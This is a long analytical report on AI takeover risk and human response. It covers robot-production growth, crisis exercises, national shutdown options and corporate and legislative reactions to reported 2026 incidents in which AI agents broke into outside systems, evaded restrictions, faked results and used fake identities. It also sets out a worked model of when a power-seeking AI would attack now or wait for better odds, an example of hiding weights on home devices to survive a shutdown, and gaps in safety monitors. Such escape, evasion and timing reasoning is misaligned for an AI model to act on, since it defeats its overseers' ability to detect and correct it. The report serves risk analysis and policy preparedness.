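Even perfect robots would take time to build. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the research organisation Forethought, estimate that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by May 2025. Suppose that an AI needed a billion to replace human labour, which is an illustrative figure. The number would have to grow 10,000-fold:

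number of doublings = log₂(1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000) = log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3

The time this takes depends almost entirely on how long each doubling lasts.

| Time for each doubling | Time from 100,000 to one billion |
|---|---|
| Six years, as in the most recent doubling of the world's robots | about 80 years |
| Two years | about 27 years |
| One year | about 13 years |
| Six months | under 7 years |
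| One year at first, with the growth rate doubling after every three doublings | under 6 years |

The starting number matters much less. If a million robots already existed, the AI would save only 3.3 doublings.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the first doublings might take about a year once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, although one of their appendices allows for a few years. In their simplest calculation, a robot that works day and night, twice as productively as an average labourer, might do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, that work would pay for another robot in about five months.

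That is too optimistic, as they recognise, because robot makers would soon run out of existing factories. A new factory usually takes one or two years to build, and doubling the number of robots in five months would mean finishing factories in weeks. Machines, buildings and power supplies have to multiply along with the robots, and any essential equipment that is slow to make limits the rest. But practice makes production cheaper. Based on evidence from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. The last row of the table shows growth at the middle value, three.

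Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure by another method. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and calculated how fast an economy could grow if it needed no workers and reinvested everything it made. Its output would double in about a year, or well under two years with construction delays included. If it reinvested only half, doubling would take 20 months. Without fossil fuels, it would take closer to two years.

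Electricity would grow more slowly at first, taking about four years to double. Robot production could rise faster because it starts from almost nothing and can draw on existing industry. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of AI being able to do all human cognitive work. This would considerably shorten the early part of the example, since going from 100,000 to 10 million covers half of the 13.3 doublings.

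All these estimates assume that the robots work and that people allow the expansion. Lee himself expects that, once a robot with human abilities exists, producing between 100 million and a billion durable, affordable ones will take 10 to 20 years. Starting from 100,000 robots, the number would have to double every nine months to two years, which is roughly the pace Davidson, Hadshar and Binder expect. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when suitable robots will exist, and less of it is about how fast factories could then produce more.

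An AI that waited for robots would have to remain trusted through most of this growth, because most of the robots would be built near the end. At one doubling a year, 100,000 robots would become about 6.4 million after six years, and half of the final billion would appear in the last year. An AI that took power first could put people to work on the factories, as the AI systems do in the special economic zones of *AI 2027*. Davidson and Hadshar think AIs could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, before robots replaced those workers. They get this figure by multiplying the gains from more productive workers, better-run firms and a larger manual workforce.

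An AI could also win a war without a billion robots. Binder points out that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, including of weapons. If an AI controlled such an economy, it could overpower human armies while still relying on human miners and electricians. Those workers could stop its factories by refusing to work, but they would do so under the threat of its weapons.

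## How would companies and governments respond?

Workers can refuse to run an AI's factories, engineers can cut its power and officials can order them to do so, but only if they know that the AI is trying to take control. The same AI behaviour could therefore end as a minor incident or a disaster, depending on whether people notice it, identify the cause correctly and act in time.

The incidents of summer 2026 showed how much response times can vary. AISI's staff stopped every test run within an hour of noticing unusual traffic, while OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Delay matters most when an AI can copy itself. If the number of copies doubled every day, a week's delay would mean 128 times as many copies. But a fast response could be worse than a slow one if it targeted the wrong culprit.

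### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", a two-hour crisis exercise that RAND ran four times from spring 2025 with different players. In each run, 11 to 14 players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis. About a third of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

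In the first of two turns, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

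In all four runs, what the players did in the first turn depended on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. It is hard for a government to mobilise against a country while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess could start a conflict between the two states best placed to stop the AI. An AI that wanted more time would have a reason to encourage that mistake, much as the AIs in *AI 2027* play the American and Chinese governments off against each other.

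The players did find some steps that made sense no matter who was responsible. They could better defend critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

After learning that AI was to blame, all four groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups also discussed what to tell the public, and both were divided. Some players wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, as civil defence. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

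The players found that the government lacked many basic capabilities. It could not quickly analyse an AI model or trace an attack to its source, and most of the experts who might do so work for AI companies. It also had no good way to find the connected machines most at risk and shut down only those. The players wanted a back channel to China set up in advance, communications that the AI had not compromised, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. Some suggested building physical off-switches into machines, because an AI might control the software ones.

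The exercise is weak evidence that a real response would fail. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but RAND had chosen a scenario in which the AI had already spread worldwide. The finding about attribution depends less on that choice, because the dilemma over China arose before the players knew an AI was involved or how far it had spread.

### Missing plans and thresholds

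In Washington on 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran an exercise about an earlier stage of a crisis, which it describes in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Participants played US agencies and foreign governments. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, then signs of foreign interference, then hints that China might have developed AI with human-level general ability. They had to decide how to respond before they could verify any of this. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all.

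RAND researchers looked for plans to handle a loss of control over AI and found gaps at every stage (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*). Detection relies on AI developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. The industry's safety frameworks set no clear threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency. Containment may also fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anybody notices. The researchers recommend that companies hold regular drills, and that governments protect whistleblowers and consider mandatory incident reporting.

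The missing threshold may be the most damaging of these gaps. Without one, whoever sees the first signs has to argue for an expensive shutdown on weak evidence, probably against colleagues with a deadline. A government would have even less evidence. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a key finding of IST's survey of 111 national security experts was that the US government cannot verify what the leading AI companies claim. The experts named speed and legal frameworks as the biggest obstacles to dealing with AI threats.

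### Accidents and adversaries

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts catastrophic losses of control by the response they require, first separating cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. A response plan is useful only in the first kind of case. For the second, people have to act beforehand by making infrastructure robust enough that they could still recover. For example, they could fit power stations with physical shutdown controls that only humans can operate, or build robots whose hardware blocks commands that lack cryptographic authorisation.

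Gruetzemacher then divides the costly cases into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial case, an AI deliberately works against human control. In an accidental case, no AI does, but AI systems may interact too fast for people to supervise, or people may depend on them too heavily to switch them off.

A fast accident should stop once people break the connections that sustain it. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall sharply, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Gruetzemacher proposes similar circuit breakers for AI, which would act automatically and be quick to reset. But an adversary would adapt to a brief interruption, so for that case he recommends increasingly severe measures, each of which stays in force until people have verified that the threat is gone.

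Verifying that an AI is gone could be very hard. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI hides pieces of its weights across many home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the restrictions are ending, the program reassembles the AI. It would run very slowly on those devices, but it would know what had gone wrong the first time.

The table gives his measures at three levels of severity.

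| Severity | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalating measures against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: at most one data centre | Automatic off-switches, isolation, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| Class 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, divided national networks, limits on compute | Network shutdowns, denial of compute, coordinated international action |
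| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries, separation of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

If people mistook an adversary for an accident and used the wrong column, the quick reset would give the adversary back its servers. The opposite mistake might keep essential services offline while people searched for an enemy that didn't exist. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his scheme, but the RAND players wanted a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack and had none.

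The agents at OpenAI would have been hard to classify in July. They got around restrictions and rebuilt their message board after a repair, as an adversary would, but they were trying to pass a test. In unclear cases like this, it seems sensible to assume an adversary at first if the response is limited to Class 0 measures, which do little harm, but at Class 2 the same assumption could lead to many deaths.

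### Could people shut everything down?

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assesses three extreme measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. He assumes an imminent, catastrophic threat from an AI that has spread around the world or is about to. He leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

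The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land, the United States would need:

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Many computers might survive even the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions, because buildings weaken it. A windowless, metal-clad building reduces it about tenfold. The power grid is more exposed, but people depend on it too. Other nuclear powers could also easily mistake the explosions for a first strike.

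The government could also try to shut down the internet by making the largest network operators withdraw the routes that carry traffic, but most of those operators are probably outside the United States. It could instead target the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate the system's 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations are headquartered in the United States. Shutting down the servers would probably make most lookups fail after a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

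Physically disconnecting the internet would be even harder. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would still carry some. None of these methods would remove the AI from machines it had already reached, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

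The third option is to use other software against the AI. One program might copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the computing power the AI needs, while another might find the AI and delete it. Nobody has built such tools for this purpose, and they could themselves escape control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so preventing that situation matters most. An AI confined to a few data centres would be much easier to stop, so the first days matter a great deal.

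Leaders might hesitate even if a shutdown would work. Let p be the chance that the AI causes a catastrophe if nobody stops it, q the chance that a shutdown prevents this, L the loss from the catastrophe and C the cost of the shutdown. On a simple comparison of expected losses, a shutdown is worthwhile only if:

p × q × L > C

If a shutdown did a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe and had a 50% chance of preventing it, leaders would need to put the probability of catastrophe above 20% for a shutdown to be worthwhile. Intelligence gathered in the first days might not justify an estimate that high. Reserves of food, medicine and power would reduce the harm from a shutdown, and Gruetzemacher expects that leaders would then be more willing to act. He also suggests that credible preparations could deter an AI from attempting a takeover.

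### What companies changed after July 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic, AISI and Meta had reported incidents of their own by early August. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how OpenAI then changed its emergency procedure. When an AI monitor flags dangerous reasoning by an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is the kind of threshold Somani and colleagues found missing, and it lets staff stop an agent without first proving the danger.

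The procedure works only if the monitor catches the problem. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told the US Senate in September that in 2025 researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in ways people could not fully understand. Monitoring at other companies also has gaps. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The system missed half of the attacks on every run and caught only eight on every run.

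Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss before any customer comes to harm. But the loss was limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

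In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and proposed three steps, as reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check safety practices, report incidents and examine how models are trained. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

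Amodei does not propose to halt training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. That step would help with verification, since evaluators would already be inside a company when something went wrong. At OpenAI, outside researchers arrived after the event and had six days. But outside evaluators don't slow development by themselves, so the slowdown depends on the second and third steps. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

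### What governments did

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill that would let federal officials order AI models shut down. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of six House members also proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. The shutdown proposal was slightly less quick than it seems, because the draft bill on Lieu's website is timestamped 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

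The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models and cut off users, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them. In an emergency, the department could order a company to restrict a model or shut it down. An appeal to the department would not suspend the order. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

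It is doubtful whether the bill would have covered the incidents that drew attention to it. It applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately probing a system for flaws), and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the break-in at Hugging Face happened outside the test, but the draft is unclear on this point. The bill also covers only companies that sell access to the technology and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Most of the July activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not released, so the company could argue that it was exempt.

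Some exclusion for testing is reasonable, since companies run many experiments designed to make models misbehave, and a report on each would be useless. But an exclusion this broad could miss incidents inside a developer's own computers, where its newest models run first. On 6 August, Ted Lieu cited the agents' unauthorised hacks as a reason to pass the bill quickly (Lieu's office, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

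Pressure on the companies grew over the following weeks. On 11 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that 51 House Democrats had written to the two companies and called for hearings. OpenAI said in September that it was itself pushing for mandatory national safety requirements (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026). On 29 September, an advocacy group sued OpenAI in California, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers.

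A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI the next day. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed out that criminal law usually depends on human intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure. Strict liability would give companies a stronger reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it would do less to prevent a takeover, because no court could make a company pay afterward.

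Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did, and Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar worry. But Senator Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. Gallego's argument is plausible for agents that visibly cause trouble, but weaker for systems that seem to be working well.

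International measures have been slower or weaker. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

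The European Union has a law it can enforce, the AI Act. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks by mid-October, but lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. Some argue that its research exemption covers such tests, which would leave much the same gap as the American bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

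### Prompt, or late and narrow?

An optimist could take these five months as a sign that institutions react once harm is visible. Companies disclosed embarrassing failures, changed their procedures and, in one case, held back a model. Politicians crossed party lines. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The US government can also act quickly under existing law. In June 2026, before the hacks, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

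A pessimist could point out that almost every response came after the damage, and that many addressed only the kind of incident that had just occurred. Even the number of incidents is uncertain. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied users, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. So far, though, outsiders depend largely on what companies choose to share.

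Both readings fit part of the evidence, because the pace depended on who had to agree. Companies acted within days or weeks on changes they could make alone. Steps that required rivals, legislators or other countries to agree took months or remained voluntary. This is a reason for moderate optimism about an AI confined to one developer's computers, provided the developer notices it. There is less reason for optimism about takeover paths that spread through the economy, where a company or country that holds back alone may lose business.

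The response to minor incidents may also be a poor guide to the response to a major one. Within about four hours of the first attack on 11 September 2001, American authorities had cleared the skies of civilian aircraft, and within weeks Congress had passed sweeping new security laws. A deadly AI attack might produce similar urgency, but a government acting urgently can still pick the wrong target. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because many officials and voters wrongly linked Iraq to the 2001 attacks.

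### When there is nothing to react to

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will probably emerge gradually, as models gain influence over society, the economy and decision-making. A gradual takeover might never include an attack, an escape or even a broken rule. In the institute's *Q&A* on the subject, its researchers say the most dangerous scenario is losing control so slowly that nobody notices until it is too late.

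Most of the responses described so far depend on a triggering event. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, along with concealment from monitors, resistance to shutdown and the pursuit of unintended goals. Suppose instead that a bank lets AI approve its loans, then set its strategy, and finally choose its managers, with profits rising at each step. The AI does what the bank asked, so its conduct would not trigger the law. There is also no attacker to identify, because thousands of organisations have each made a similar choice.

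Gruetzemacher calls this "slow capture" and places it among the accidental cases, for which he generally recommends circuit breakers. Circuit breakers are poorly suited to slow capture. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall by a set percentage in a day, but there is no comparable sudden change when people lose control over many years. Someone would have to choose a limit in advance, such as the share of a bank's decisions that AI may make without review, and defend it even when nothing seemed wrong.

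A slow change gives people more time for elections, court cases and protests. But the cost of reversing course (C in the shutdown formula) would rise every year, as firms closed their manual systems and workers lost the skills to run them. Leaders would therefore need ever stronger evidence of danger to justify switching the AI systems off.

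## How much warning would there be?

People can stop a takeover only between the first clear sign of it and the last moment when they still could. They need part of that time to recognise the sign, agree on what it means and carry out a decision. If the interval were twelve months and these steps took eight, for example, they would have four months to spare. If AI progressed twice as fast, the interval might shrink to six months while the steps still took eight, and people would act two months too late.

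### Fast and slow takeoff

The amount of warning depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months or even days, so the first clear sign might come only shortly before the last chance to act. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea that a machine could rapidly improve itself, which researchers now call recursive self-improvement, to I. J. Good in 1965.

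A slow takeoff lasts years. In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates, output would take more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast. It would still give more warning than a fast one, because companies would first use weaker AI systems throughout the economy, and some of those systems would fail in public.

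Whether self-improvement runs away depends on how much each advance speeds up the next. Suppose that an amount of progress that used to take a year now takes six months, and that each further step of the same size takes a fixed fraction r of the time of the one before. If r is below 1, all the steps together take:

total time = 6 months ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose the first step takes 6 months and each later step takes r times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, the steps take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and the whole infinite series takes a year. If r is 0.9, it takes five years. If good ideas get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them, r is 1 and the steps never get shorter. Physical limits would eventually end any real series.

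In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built a detailed model of this feedback, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He measured takeoff from the point where AI could perform 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to the point where it could perform all of them. The model's central quantity is effective compute, the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Davidson guessed that the second system would need about 10,000 times as much of it as the first. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods add a factor of six, as Ho and colleagues estimate. Effective compute then grows 24-fold a year:

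years = log(10,000) ÷ log(24) ≈ 2.9

If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve, the factor of six would become 36, and takeoff would last about 1.9 years. Davidson's median, which allowed for AI gradually taking over research on chips and software, was about three years. The factor of 10,000 is a weak point because it was a judgement, not a measurement. With a factor of 100 instead, the first calculation gives about a year and a half.

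### How much AI speeds up AI research

Davidson had to guess how much AI would accelerate research, but companies can now try to measure it. In early 2025, METR found in an experiment that software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. By February 2026, METR (2026) believed that developers were benefiting more from the tools, although its new data were too unreliable to estimate how much.

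Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of task models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. It previously doubled about every seven months. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase in merged code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

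By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' work.

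Such figures can be impressive without meaning that AI progress as a whole is much faster. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering raises the overall pace only 1.15 to 1.2 times, since researchers also need ideas, data and compute for experiments. A standard formula shows why:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ k)

Here f is the share of the process that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. If f is 40% and k is 1.6, the overall speed-up is about 1.18 times. Even if AI did that 40% instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 1.67 times. To double the pace of progress, AI would have to speed up at least half of the process.

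The best outside evidence of faster AI progress covers one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that they saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

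The estimate is fragile, though. As Lorica notes, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, but attributed it to the introduction of reasoning models.

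Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this situation, "dramatically accelerated progress", which means at least twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November, the company said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If so, almost four months passed before outsiders could say publicly that the threshold had been crossed.

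Cotra also points out that a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which is the case where r is about 0.5. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark makes a less aggressive forecast in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), putting the chance that an AI fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Anthropic has also described a future in which the trend stalls, perhaps because of a lack of chips, power or good research judgement. It thinks this is unlikely, but a stall would give governments the most time. One year of faster progress at one company is too little evidence to settle the value of r, and the amount of warning depends heavily on it, rising from one year if r is 0.5 to five years if r is 0.9.

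### What would make an AI seek power

Rapid progress would give people less time, but they might still get a clear sign if a misaligned AI tried to take power before it was strong enough to succeed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described three groups of conditions under which an AI would try to take power.

The first condition is agency. The AI has to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and it has to consider plans that involve gaining power. The second is motivation. The AI has to care about some outcome in the world over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may have no time to hack into extra servers, even if they would help. The agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly met much of the first condition, but their goals seem to have ended with their test.

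Carlsmith expects companies to create both conditions, or something close to them, because customers want assistants that can run a project or a firm. He is less sure about the third condition, incentive, which requires that seeking power be the AI's best option overall. He compares an AI to an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Most people in her position presumably wouldn't try. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job.

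Classic arguments for AI takeover did not need this calculation because they assumed an AI so powerful that it was almost certain to win. If such an AI disliked one route to power, it could choose another. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not inevitable, that an AI would be in this position after a fast takeoff. The first superintelligence would probably appear among many slightly weaker AI systems, some of them guarding it. The guards would help only if they didn't join it or rebel separately.

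An AI without such an advantage has good reason to hold back. If it failed, people might delete it, retrain it or watch its successors much more closely.

### Acting now or waiting

A simple calculation shows when a power-seeking AI would reveal itself early. Leave other payoffs aside for the moment, and suppose that the AI only wants to maximise its chance of eventually taking control. It gets one attempt. Acting now is better if:

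chance of success now > chance of surviving unchanged × chance of success later

An AI "survives unchanged" if nobody replaces it or retrains it to want something else. If an attempt to take over has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance later, waiting gives the AI a better overall chance when its probability of surviving unchanged is above 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%.

How long the AI has to wait therefore matters a great deal. Suppose its developer has a 50% chance of replacing it each year. If its chance of success will reach 60% in one year, waiting gives it a 0.5 × 60% = 30% chance overall, three times its chance if it acts now. If reaching 60% takes three years, its chance of surviving that long is only 12.5%, and waiting gives it a 7.5% chance overall, so it should act now. A fast takeoff could thus mean fewer early attempts, as well as less time to respond to them.

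Systems that expect to be replaced may make early, weak takeover attempts, most of which would fail. Systems that see no threat to their goals may give no warning. These could include an AI that expects to be replaced, if it thinks its successor will share its goals. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has no need to hurry because it designs its successor, Agent-5.

Better defences can make an AI more or less likely to wait before attempting a takeover. If an AI had a 10% chance of success now, and it noticed that people had cut its later chance from 60% to 15%, it would need at least a 67% chance of surviving until then to make waiting worthwhile. Some AI systems that would have waited would therefore try at once. Early attempts give people useful information, but each one is also a risk.

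The calculation changes again if the AI gets some value from never attempting a takeover, which Carlsmith calls "non-rogue satisfaction". Suppose the AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and a peaceful existence at 30. An attempt now has a 10% chance of success and is worth 10, so the AI will not make one. At 60% odds, an attempt is worth 60, and the same AI would try if it got the chance. While its odds were below 30%, it would behave just like an AI that would never rebel.

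Making failure worse for the AI helps close this gap. If failure were worth −50, an attempt now would be worth −35 and the later one 60 − 20 = 40. A peaceful existence worth 50 would then beat both. Developers could, for example, monitor AI systems more closely to make an attempt less attractive, or give them more of what they want to make peace more attractive. Neither would help much against an AI that was almost sure to win.

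Real systems may not calculate like this, and they may misjudge their chances, but this reasoning still helps to interpret the record so far. Companies replace their models often, so an AI with long-term ambitions of its own would have had reason to try to take over early. The investigations of the summer incidents found no AI that did so. This is mildly reassuring about today's models, but much less so about later ones that expect to last or to shape their successors.

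### A scale for the warning signs

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology proposed tracking such signs with a method borrowed from intelligence agencies. It separates indicators, which are behaviours that would be worrying, from indications, which are documented cases of them. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong goal) and a gradual drift away from safe behaviour. The warning levels run from 0 to 5.

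| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | None in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across different uses, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
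| 5 | Controls and corrections no longer work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

In August, IST placed the summer's incidents at Level 2. They went beyond Level 1 because the agents, though they were taking tests, had reached real systems. The incidents also shared one indicator, the unauthorised acquisition of resources.

The institute's own criteria could support a higher level. In the most serious case at AISI, where an agent used fake identities to promote malicious code, IST found resource acquisition, deception and manipulation together. Two such indicators in one system are a sign of Level 3, and three in one case are a sign of Level 4. But the safeguards were off and there were few incidents, which doesn't fit well with the "widespread" incidents of Level 4. The framework joins many of its criteria with "and/or" and has no rule for which should prevail when they conflict, so two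 careful analysts could rate the same event two levels apart.

The institute acknowledges more basic limits. AI might cause a loss of control in ways nobody has thought to list. By Level 4 the systems might already be widely used, and at the highest levels they might act too fast for people to contain them. A scale of incidents also gives no warning of an AI that is waiting to act.

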